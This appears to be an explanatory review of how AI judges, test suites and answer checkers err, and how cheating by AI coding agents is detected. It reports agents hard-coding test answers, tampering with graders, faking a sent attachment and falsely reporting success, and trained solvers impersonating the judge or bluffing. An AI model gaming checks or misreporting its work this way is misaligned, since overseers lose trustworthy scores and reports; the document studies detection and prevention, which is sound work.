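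Narrow tests can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally skilled model that hadn't seen the notes would probably have failed.

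OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

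Nobody in this audit closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. But *broken* covers many kinds of fault, including vague or misleading instructions. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, classes only 15% to 24% of tasks as unsolvable.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least 56 to 105 of them. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied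 solutions from the projects' histories.

### Would the project accept the patch?

The research organization METR compared the tests with software maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). METR also mixed in human-written patches known to be good, which showed how often maintainers reject acceptable work (LeadDev, *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*). After adjusting for this, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

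Even when maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass the tests, the tests can catch more than half of all bad patches, because some bad patches fail the tests. Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass, maintainers would reject 30 of those, and all 40 patches that fail are bad. The tests then catch 40 of 70 bad patches, or 57%.

Maintainers also apply a stricter standard than the tests, since a patch can fix a bug and still be too untidy to accept. METR notes that, unlike human developers, the AI agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, couldn't revise their work after feedback. The result is therefore evidence that passing tests is a poor substitute for maintainers' approval, and weaker evidence that half of the passing patches don't work.

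### Answer checkers in mathematics

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on models' answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. One checker rejected "45°" because the answer key had "π/4". GPT-4o provided the ground truth by comparing each answer with the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, rejected 5% of right answers on the easiest dataset and 12% on the hardest. On questions from science and other subjects, it rejected 53%.

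The researchers report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, which doesn't directly give the detection rate. Math-Verify's precision was 0.988 on the hardest mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1. At that precision, if only 5% of the answers were wrong, the checker would have accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones. Another of the paper's results lets us estimate the actual detection rate. A random guesser labelled as correct some of the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and 18% of those were right, so roughly 18% of all the rejected answers were right. This implies that about a third of all the answers were wrong and that Math-Verify caught about 98% of the wrong ones.

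Huang and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. Compared with the rules alone, the best version on Skywork-OR1 cut false alarms from 12.3% to 2.4%, while detection fell from about 98% to about 96.5%. This raised J from 0.86 to about 0.94. But these figures come from ordinary answers, and they found that empty or garbled text could fool many model-based checkers.

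Language models can also be much worse than rule-based programs at checking answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares one checker of each kind on 500 answers to MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. It accepted one response that ended in a long run of empty answer boxes, although the correct answer was −50. Both checkers rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had 448/15625, which is exactly equal.

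Gupta and Joshi report the language model's errors as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, but these are shares of all 500 answers. If R answers were right,

J = 1 − 81/R − 168/(500 − R)

J is highest when R is about 205, and even then it is only 0.04. The language model's verdicts therefore carried almost no information, however many of the answers were right. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers. At least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were right, and the checker's false-alarm rate was at least 16%.

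| Checker and material | Source | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, Skywork-OR1 | Huang and colleagues | about 98% | 12.3% | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify, then a language model, Skywork-OR1 | Huang and colleagues | about 96.5% | 2.4% | 0.94 |
| Rules, MATH-500 | *Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* | 100% | at least 16% | at most 0.84 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | *Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* | unknown | unknown | at most 0.04 |
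| TinyV, a small model, on answers the rules had rejected | *Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* | 97% | 7% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, with artificially altered wrong answers | Gupta and Joshi | 98% | 39% | 0.59 |

The last row shows that a model-based checker can also err mainly by rejecting right answers. The rates in the table depend on the answers being checked as well as on the checker. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more right answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder questions whose answers are harder to match.

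Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject correct answers, without having anyone label answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the default setting, 93% of Math-Verify's failures involved spaces or punctuation, which should be easy to fix.

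These percentages depend on Xin's choice of rewrites, so they don't show how often the checkers fail in use. Math-Verify's default setting accepted only 80% of the rewrites, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the checker accepted 88% to 95% of real correct answers in mathematics. Xin's method is better suited to finding specific faults. For example, one of the four checkers treats two numbers as equal if they differ by 0.01% or less. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer it could read when the correct number was 10,000 or more. Its overall detection rate of 84% for these errors doesn't show this failure on larger numbers.

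### Repairing the tests

The most obvious fix is to add tests. CodeContests+, the source of the programming problems in the debate experiments, adds tests written by language models to the earlier CodeContests collection. Elasky and colleagues report that the new tests accept more correct programs and fewer wrong ones than the originals. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effort on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, where increasing the number of tests 80-fold cut models' pass rates by up to 29%.

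New tests can lower the pass rate by rejecting correct programs. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, some programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong. In an attempt to repair tests for larger coding tasks, 62% of the tests written by a language model were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

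Elasky and colleagues tried to fix the tasks as well as the tests. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks, and its tests run 99% of the branches in the reference code, but that doesn't show that they check for the right result. The researchers had models debate each task, then gave a language model the transcript, specification, tests and reference solution. If the models argued well for conflicting positions on a program, the task itself might be at fault.

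The language model found problems in 646 tasks (57%). It reported 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests so weak that a trivial program could pass. Some tasks had several problems. In one task, the tests never defined a constant that the program was supposed to read, so every program that followed the specification crashed. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

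Unlike the SWE-bench Pro audit, this one also reviewed the tasks that had passed the initial screening. Of those 494 tasks, 122 needed repairs, mostly because their tests were too weak, and 4 were too ambiguous to keep. The initial screening had therefore found 646 of the 772 problem tasks, or 84%. The repaired set, BigCodeBench+ (BCB+), changes 768 tasks and leaves 368 unchanged.

Language models did most of the checking, and the researchers compared the initial screening with a stronger model on only five transcripts. The process independently found 9 of 10 faults that users had reported publicly, which is better evidence that it catches real faults. Every new test also had to accept the reference solution. This prevents some false alarms, but such a test can still reject other correct programs, as the test that expected [2, 7] did.

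Debate had looked much worse on the original tasks, where judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests. A better explanation than the one Elasky and colleagues give is that debate convinced judges that valid programs were valid, and the tests then counted each acceptance as a missed error, as in the task about the series of dates. Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests hurt debate in particular because a critic can win by pointing out that a valid program will fail one. But a judge persuaded by that argument would reject the program, as the tests did, which would lower the 90%.

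### A perfect judge and a faulty oracle

When a test suite or answer key supplies the ground truth, its errors count against the judge, just as a human reviewer's labelling mistakes do. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on 1,000 outputs, 200 of which are bad. The oracle that scores the judge passes 5% of the bad outputs and fails 5% of the clean ones. It therefore labels 230 outputs as bad, 190 correctly and 40 wrongly. The judge correctly passes those 40, but they count as missed errors, so its measured detection rate is 190 out of 230, or 83%. The judge also flags the 10 bad outputs that the oracle passed, and these count as false alarms.

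The distortion again grows as bad outputs become rarer:

| Truly bad outputs in 1,000 | Labelled bad by the oracle | Measured detection rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 230 | 83% | 1.3% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 95 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 59 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.16 |

Nearly all of the distortion comes from right answers that the oracle rejects, because these are counted as errors the judge missed. An overly strict test suite therefore makes a judge look too lenient. Math-Verify rejected 53% of right answers outside mathematics. If 20% of answers were wrong and a checker with that rejection rate caught them all, a perfect judge would appear to catch only 32% of errors.

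Even a small error rate in the tests could make the debate judge's detection rate look too low. The judge caught 173 of the 258 programs that the tests marked as faulty, or 67%. If 20 of the 85 programs it seemed to miss were actually correct, its true detection rate would be 73%, even though the tests would have rejected fewer than 3% of correct programs.

A faulty oracle can also rank judges wrongly. A judge that made the same mistakes as the oracle in the example would have a measured J of 1, higher than the perfect judge's 0.81. This could happen if the judge had learned the oracle's error patterns, such as rejecting answers in an unusual format.

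If 200 of 1,000 outputs are bad, the perfect judge and the oracle disagree on only 50, so experts could read all 50 to find the oracle's errors. As with a panel of judges, they would also need to read a random sample of the outputs on which the two agree to find any shared errors.

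## Detecting cheating in the records of AI agents

A test suite can pass a faulty program because its tests happen to miss the fault. An AI agent that can open files and run commands can also cause the false pass itself, for example by copying the expected answers into its program. The score is the same either way, so developers ask a judge to examine the agent's record, which consists of its messages, the commands it ran, the replies it received and the work it submitted. The judge has to decide whether the agent cheated, so in this section the bad outputs are cheating runs and the clean outputs are honest runs.

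### Where cheating begins

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, along with a file of tests that the agents could read and edit. A program that looks up the expected outputs in that file is clearly cheating. A program that solves small inputs by brute force and prints the same default answer for every large one is harder to classify. The agent may have been gaming the tests, or it may have failed to find a better method within its ten minutes. *EvilGenie* calls such programs heuristic solutions and doesn't count them as cheating. This choice makes a large difference because, on well-specified problems, 20.7% of the programs from Anthropic's Claude Code were heuristic solutions, while 2.1% contained hard-coded answers.

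Faulty tests make the label even less certain. Nine of the problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several right answers. Each of the three agents hard-coded answers to between two and four of them. On one problem, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each output, with no rule to determine it. Claude's program calculated the right value, then adjusted the format whenever it recognized a test case. GPT-5, acting as a judge, called this cheating, but the researchers did not.

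Researchers also disagree about whether failed attempts to cheat count. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) count a forbidden step as a violation whether or not it affects the score. One of their agents found a way to write into a folder it had no permission to change, but the grader rejected the file and gave it zero. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) instead told their judges to disregard rule-breaking during exploration unless its results remained in the submitted solution. Flagging the same run could therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under the other.

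### Three studies that disagree

In *EvilGenie*, the AI judges read the problem and the final program, but not the agent's actions. Gabor and colleagues tested seven models as judges on 308 programs from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5 flagged 12 programs, 9 of them correctly, and missed 2 other cases of cheating. (The paper mentions 12 true cases, but its counts add up to 11.) These counts give a detection rate of 82%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a J of 0.81. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 52% to 95%. On the well-specified problems, GPT-5 caught all four cases and raised one false alarm.

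The researchers also held back up to ten tests for each problem and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Across 462 programs, including those from Google's Gemini CLI, this rule flagged 14, and 7 of them were cheating. It missed another 7 cheating programs, four because they also passed the hidden tests and three because they failed the visible ones. The detection rate was 50% and the false-alarm rate 1.6%, for a J of 0.48.

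Both detection rates may be too high. People reviewed only 27 submissions, mostly ones that an automatic check had flagged. Apart from some spot checks, the researchers assumed the rest were honest. If all the checks had missed five more cheating programs among the 308, GPT-5's detection rate would be 56%.

Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on longer tasks, where a judge also missed 16.7% of cheating but flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs. At those rates, the judge would have caught 15 cases and flagged about 35 honest runs, so fewer than a third of its flags would have been correct despite a J of 0.79.

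*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) used longer records, averaging 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, with instructions to make the cheating subtle and gradual. Three software engineers checked the records, leaving 268 with cheating and 249 without. Judges read the records one at a time or in groups of up to ten.

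The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single records and 63% on groups of records. These figures are macro-F1 scores, not the share of cheating that the judge caught. On a set with this mix of records, a judge could score 45% by catching about 12% of the cheating with no false alarms, or by flagging roughly a fifth of the records at random. Random flagging can't score above 50%, so GPT-5.2 did better than chance on groups.

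Comparing records may help a judge recognize what is unusual about one of them, or it may just make the judge more likely to flag records. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of the cheating, although the same model had written it. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged ten records together, the largest gain of any model. A judge that flags very few records could improve this much just by flagging more, without becoming better at telling cheating from honest work.

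The judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of the benign records. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign that judges handle benign records consistently. But each judge may also have flagged records that the others passed, so its own false-alarm rate could be well above 3.5%. J can't be calculated without that rate.

Zheng and colleagues found much worse detection in real records. From more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, they assembled a set of 456 that three annotators had each reviewed. For a sample of these runs, drawn from 26 tasks, they gave a judge the task, the agent's record and the score. The judge assessed each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, so J is about −0.28. The description of the sample is ambiguous, but the rates fit 40 runs of each kind, with 14 cheating runs and 25 honest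 ones flagged.

| Study and method | Material | Cheating / other runs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 | Problem and final program | 11 / 297 | 82% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Gabor and colleagues, hidden tests | Test results | 14 / 448 | 50% | 1.6% | 0.48 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, several judges | Synthetic records | 268 / 249 | Not given | At least 3.5% | Unknown |
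| Zheng and colleagues, record only | Task, record and score | 40 / 40 | 35% | 62.5% | −0.28 |
| Zheng and colleagues, full system | Record and evaluation logs | 60 / 84 | 83% | 4% | 0.80 |

### Whether missing evidence explains the difference

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent's record alone isn't enough to detect cheating reliably. Their judge saw neither the grader's source code nor the logs of the machine that ran the evaluation. The record shows what an agent attempted, but a reader may need the grader's code to know whether the attempt could have worked, and the logs to know whether it did. In many of their cases, the agent had tried to exploit a weakness that the grader didn't have. The annotators could settle these cases only because the grader's output had survived.

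The full system in the last row of the table reads the host's logs, including which files the grader used and where the score came from. It flagged 50 of 60 cheating runs and 3 of 84 honest ones. It gave no verdict on another 18, which count as passed in the table. This is a large improvement, but the honest runs were probably easier to judge than those in the record-only test. In 34 of them, a program ran the task's reference solution, and in the other 50 the agent had guidance based on that solution.

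Besides using different evidence from the record-only judge, the system divides the question among six AI auditors, each of which sees only the material relevant to its part. The paper describes two cases in detail, and in both the decisive evidence was the submitted file and its history of edits. In one, an agent had submitted a program that altered a simulated robot during grading so that almost any movement would pass. A judge reading the whole record could have seen the same edits, so the system may have succeeded because it asked the narrow question of whether the file did what the task intended.

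Missing evidence also doesn't explain a negative J, because a judge without evidence should have a J near zero. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for J is −0.47 to −0.06. The judge therefore seems to have reacted to something more common in honest runs, or to have used a different definition of cheating from the annotators. An agent that notices a loophole and discusses why it shouldn't use it might look more suspicious than one that uses it without comment. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't analyse the judge's reasons.

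GPT-5 did far better in *EvilGenie*, even though it had less evidence and saw none of the agent's actions. Most of the cheating it had to find was visible in a short program. Its two misses still support the argument about evidence. Both involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge hadn't seen the test, so a program written to satisfy it may have looked like an honest mistake.

The studies differ in several other ways. Contest programs are much shorter than the records of agents working on professional tasks, and the cheating in the synthetic records was designed to be subtle. Zheng and colleagues drew their sample from tasks with known loopholes, whereas most of the contest problems gave an agent no particular reason to cheat. The strength of the judge is unlikely to explain the different results, because the worst result came from the newest model, Claude Opus 5. To find out how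 much the evidence matters, researchers would need to give one judge the same runs once with the grader's code and the logs and once without them.

Judges missed some cheating in the synthetic records because of how they interpreted the evidence they had. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges often passed a record because the user in it had accepted the shortcut, or because the agent had been open about taking it. Judges also dismissed some cheating as poor engineering. A clearer definition of cheating might correct these verdicts, but more logs wouldn't.

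### How *BAITBENCH* checked its judges

Prasad and colleagues made cheating easier to recognize by planting shortcuts in the tasks. They gave seven agents three kinds of data-analysis task. In one, the agent had to predict a number for each row of a table, but the test rows came from the same sources as the training rows, so it could look up much of the answer instead. A solution that relied on the shortcut would do well on the public test but badly on the hidden test, whose data lacked the shortcut.

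Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs and on average flagged 57% of them. They agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87). GLM-5.2, whose developer had no agent in the study, agreed with each of them about as often. This makes it unlikely that the judges were favouring agents from their own developers, but all three could still make the same mistakes.

The two judges agreed with human labels less often than with each other. The researchers collected 31 human labels, concentrating on difficult runs, and 25 were usable. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25. The judges agreed with each other on 23, but the human label contradicted them on 5 of those. Agreement with the human labels would probably have been higher on a random sample. Still, the test shows that two judges can agree on a doubtful label. It is too small to give separate detection and false-alarm rates.

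Prasad and colleagues also compared scores on the hidden and public data. On the task scored by accuracy, runs labelled as cheating typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, while the other runs typically dropped by half a point. However, the judges had seen the hidden scores before giving their verdicts, so the researchers rightly call this a check of coherence, not independent validation. Withholding those scores from the judges would have made the test much stronger.

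The judges agreed least on a task whose labels were random coin flips. An honest solution should be right about half the time, and an agent could do better on the public test only by luck or by fitting its predictions to that test's labels. GPT-5.4 flagged 21% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 12%, because they differed on how large a gain could be luck. In all 41 runs that both flagged, the evidence was in the agent's history and not directly visible in the submitted code. A judge that saw only the final program, as in *EvilGenie*, would probably have missed them.

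Another AI judge examined the 681 runs that both judges had flagged across the three tasks. In 59% of them, the agent had identified the shortcut in writing or questioned whether its method was valid, then submitted the solution anyway. Such remarks could be useful evidence if a judge doesn't treat openness as an excuse.

### Checking what the agent claims

Judges can also compare an agent's final report with what happened. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to email a friend the label for returning a purchase, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had forwarded the label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. An AI auditor in the study compares each statement with what the agent had seen by then. It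 treats the result of a command as known only from the next turn, so it can't fault an agent for information the agent didn't yet have.

A claim that the whole task succeeded is harder to check in this way, because success depends on the grader. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rerun the benchmark's own grader on the saved output. They don't rely on the recorded score because it may be wrong, which could make an honest agent appear to have lied. If the agent claimed success and the rerun confirms that the task failed, the claim was false. If the grader can't run on the saved files, the claim remains unconfirmed. A confirmed false claim doesn't show that the agent knew it was false.

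A grader that an agent has fooled once will probably accept the same output again, so Sediqin and colleagues also trace where each value in a correct answer came from. A value may appear in the output of a command, in the material the agent received, or only in text that the agent typed. A value that the agent typed without any calculation is suspicious, unless the task allowed a direct answer. Where the source remains unclear, a model judges the case three times, and it counts as cheating only by majority vote. This rule accepts more missed cheating in exchange for fewer false alarms. An agent can evade the trace by inventing a number and having a program print it, which makes the number look calculated.

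On 108 professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (23%) satisfied all of the researchers' checks. The other 65 didn't necessarily involve cheating, because a pass also fails if the grader can't run again or if repeated attempts at the task give substantially different scores. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, 42% of 180 passes satisfied every check, and unstable results were the main reason for failure.

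Developers can prevent some cheating instead of detecting it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the grader in a separate environment would block four types of exploit, including reading hidden answers and tampering with the grader, in 82% to 95% of tasks. This would not help with a grader that treats a crash as a pass, or with a solution that meets every formal requirement but defeats the purpose of the task. Those cases still need a judge, and the full system costs $5 to $10 per run.

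### What the verdicts do to a measure of ability

How evaluators score cheating can change an estimate of what a model can do by more than a factor of 20. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

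The estimates can differ this much because the horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the strictest rule and within it under the other two.

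To apply the strictest rule, someone must identify the cheating. A judge with GPT-5's error rates in *EvilGenie* would leave about 45 apparent successes, 5 more than the model earned. The record-only judge in *BenchShield* would reject 25 of the 40 honest successes and accept about 20 of the 30 runs in which the model cheated. These errors nearly cancel, so it would leave about 35 apparent successes, which is also close to the true 40.

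## What happens to error rates when a model is trained on the verdicts

Most of the error rates so far were measured on models that had never been trained against the procedure being tested. Once a developer uses a judge's verdicts as rewards, the model produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. The judge's detection rate can then fall even if the judge stays the same, because the model now makes different errors.

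Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% are ordinary mistakes, and 1% are exploits (wrong answers of a kind that fools the judge). The judge passes 95% of right answers, 20% of ordinary mistakes and 99% of exploits. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the answers that pass, and the model learns to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as in the kept set.

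| Rounds of training | Right answers | Exploits | Answers passed | Detection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 66% | 78% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 96% | 2% | 93% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 95% | 2% | −0.03 |
| 50 | 88% | 12% | 95% | 1% | −0.04 |
| 100 | 49% | 51% | 97% | 1% | −0.04 |
| 150 | 11% | 89% | 99% | 1% | −0.04 |

After five rounds, nearly all the remaining errors are exploits and the judge catches almost none of them, even though the training looks successful. The exploits then slowly become dominant. A developer who saw only the share of answers passed would think the model was still improving.

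The exploits spread because the judge passes them slightly more often than right answers. If it passed only 90% of exploits, they would eventually become rare. But on a problem the model can't solve, it produces no right answers, so whichever wrong answer passes most often will spread. The initial J of 0.73 doesn't reveal this because it averages over all wrong answers. On the exploits alone, J was −0.04 from the start.

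### When honesty pays

The same comparison gives a condition for deterring misbehaviour. Let g be what a model gains by misbehaving and L what a flag costs it. On average, misbehaving earns g − TPR·L, while honest work earns −FPR·L, because the judge sometimes flags honest work too. Honesty pays if

J·L > g

To deter misbehavior with the debate judge that had a J of 0.62, the penalty for a flag must be at least 1.6 times what the model gains by misbehaving. With the language model that checked MATH-500 answers, which had a J of at most 0.04, the penalty must be at least 25 times the gain. At a J of zero, no penalty is large enough. With the record-only judge in *BenchShield*, which had a J of −0.28, a larger penalty would make cheating more attractive.

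Economists use similar reasoning about courts. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that in the standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, but they show that this symmetry fails when people are averse to risk. The symmetry is a reasonable starting point for AI models, since training usually aims to maximize average reward regardless of risk.

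False alarms matter more if the model can decline a task. Suppose honest work is worth b to the model before any penalties, and declining is worth nothing. The model will do the work only if FPR·L is less than b. A penalty that prevents both cheating and refusal must therefore lie between g/J and b/FPR, and such a penalty exists only if

g/b < J/FPR

For the two Meta judges, J/FPR is 4.2 for judge A and 6.5 for judge B. Judge B has the lower J, but because it raises fewer false alarms, it can deter dishonest work under a larger temptation without discouraging honest work.

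*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a firm that audits applicants. The firm is most accurate when it audits just enough to deter cheating. Audits beyond that level only flag more honest applicants, and eventually qualified applicants stop applying. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations would audit rarely and penalize severely, whereas a planner who counts that harm would audit more and penalize less.

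The auditor also needs an incentive. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor gains when an outside procedure, such as a debate, confirms misbehaviour and loses when the procedure clears the output. Each audit also reduces the auditor's payoff. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a confirmed catch, loses 1 for a cleared output and loses 2 for every audit, and the outside procedure catches 70% of bad outputs and flags 10% of clean ones. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than about 29% of outputs are bad. If the AI model became fully honest, the auditor would stop checking and the AI model would again benefit from cheating. A developer can avoid this by requiring random audits regardless of how many catches they produce.

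### How fast an imperfect judge teaches

When the verdict is itself the reward and a wrong answer brings no other benefit, g is zero, so any positive J should favour right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this for the training method that compares several answers to the same problem. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a positive J, wrong answers die out. With a J of zero, their share drifts at random, and with a negative J, they take over.

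For yes-or-no rewards, σ is √[y(1 − y)], where y is the share of answers flagged. Substituting this and the formula for the Matthews correlation gives

dp/dt = −η · MCC · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

A perfect check has a Matthews correlation of 1, so in this model a check's correlation equals the speed of learning from it relative to a perfect check. Learning from a judge with a correlation of 0.4 is 40% as fast.

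The equation treats all wrong answers alike. *Rate or Fate?* notes that the two error rates may drift during training, so the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. In the example with exploits, J was positive at the start and negative by the fifth round.

Real test suites have behaved more as the simple equation predicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained three families of models on suites that accepted some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. Rewarded errors didn't become more common in any family. They drifted downward in one and stayed level in the other two, whereas the equation predicts that they should disappear. The averages also don't show that close to half of the wrongly given reward went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

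### Training against a weaker judge

A persuasive phrase might fool an AI judge on every problem, whereas a program that exploits one test suite may be useless against the next. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the risk of fooling the judge in their 2026 experiment on debate training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems resembling those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. It could solve 67% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

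In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge's votes set its reward. In debate, the same model also learned to play a critic, writing a short critique before the judge voted. The researchers trained another copy with an answer checker in place of the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on how well the other methods could do. In the runs with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

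| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Judge's Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stayed stable much longer |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% | – |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was truly higher than the baseline's. They concede that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

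After the peak, accuracy in the baseline fell while the judge's approval kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off. This difference matters more because a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked on a task without known answers, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right moment is much less useful.

The decline in the judge's verdicts was probably worse than the Matthews correlation suggests. The correlation is higher than J when the judge flags fewer solutions than are wrong, as happened in the baseline. For example, if 27% of solutions are wrong and the judge flags 30% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones, J is 0.27 but the correlation is 0.39.

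Without a critic, the solver learned to write as if another participant had already approved its solution. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem faulty. About 90% of its solutions posed as the judge or the critic by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver didn't develop the same tactics, though it still took shortcuts.

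These tactics may spread easily because they work on many different problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, rewards from the answer checker improved much less on new problems than on training problems. The gap was smaller for rewards from the judge. The researchers infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.

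The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the baseline, and only half of each debate batch trained the solver, so slower training alone could have delayed the exploits. It wouldn't easily explain the higher peak, though. The solver and critic also seemed to have largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, so the plateau is probably more than a delay. A baseline run with the same reduced learning rate would have settled the question.

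### Keeping the critic in check

Debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long arguments. Accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained without such restrictions will normally learn to fool the judge. But a limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly, which may account for some of the remaining gap between debate and the answer checker.

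Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution as strongly as possible. Both ended up attacking nearly everything, because their reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution. They often pointed to steps the solver had skipped, which was useful, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues, commenting on the experiment, compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side whatever the facts. They accept this because a developer would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the debate.

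The researchers tested whether debate could compensate for a weaker judge by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The judge's correlation held up worst with no critic, better with one critique, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the weakened judge produced almost the same solver accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. Adding the reply did not help the normal judge.

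Against the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it became aggressive too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Although neither side argued well, the extra round may have helped by giving the judge a reason to check the critic's claims.

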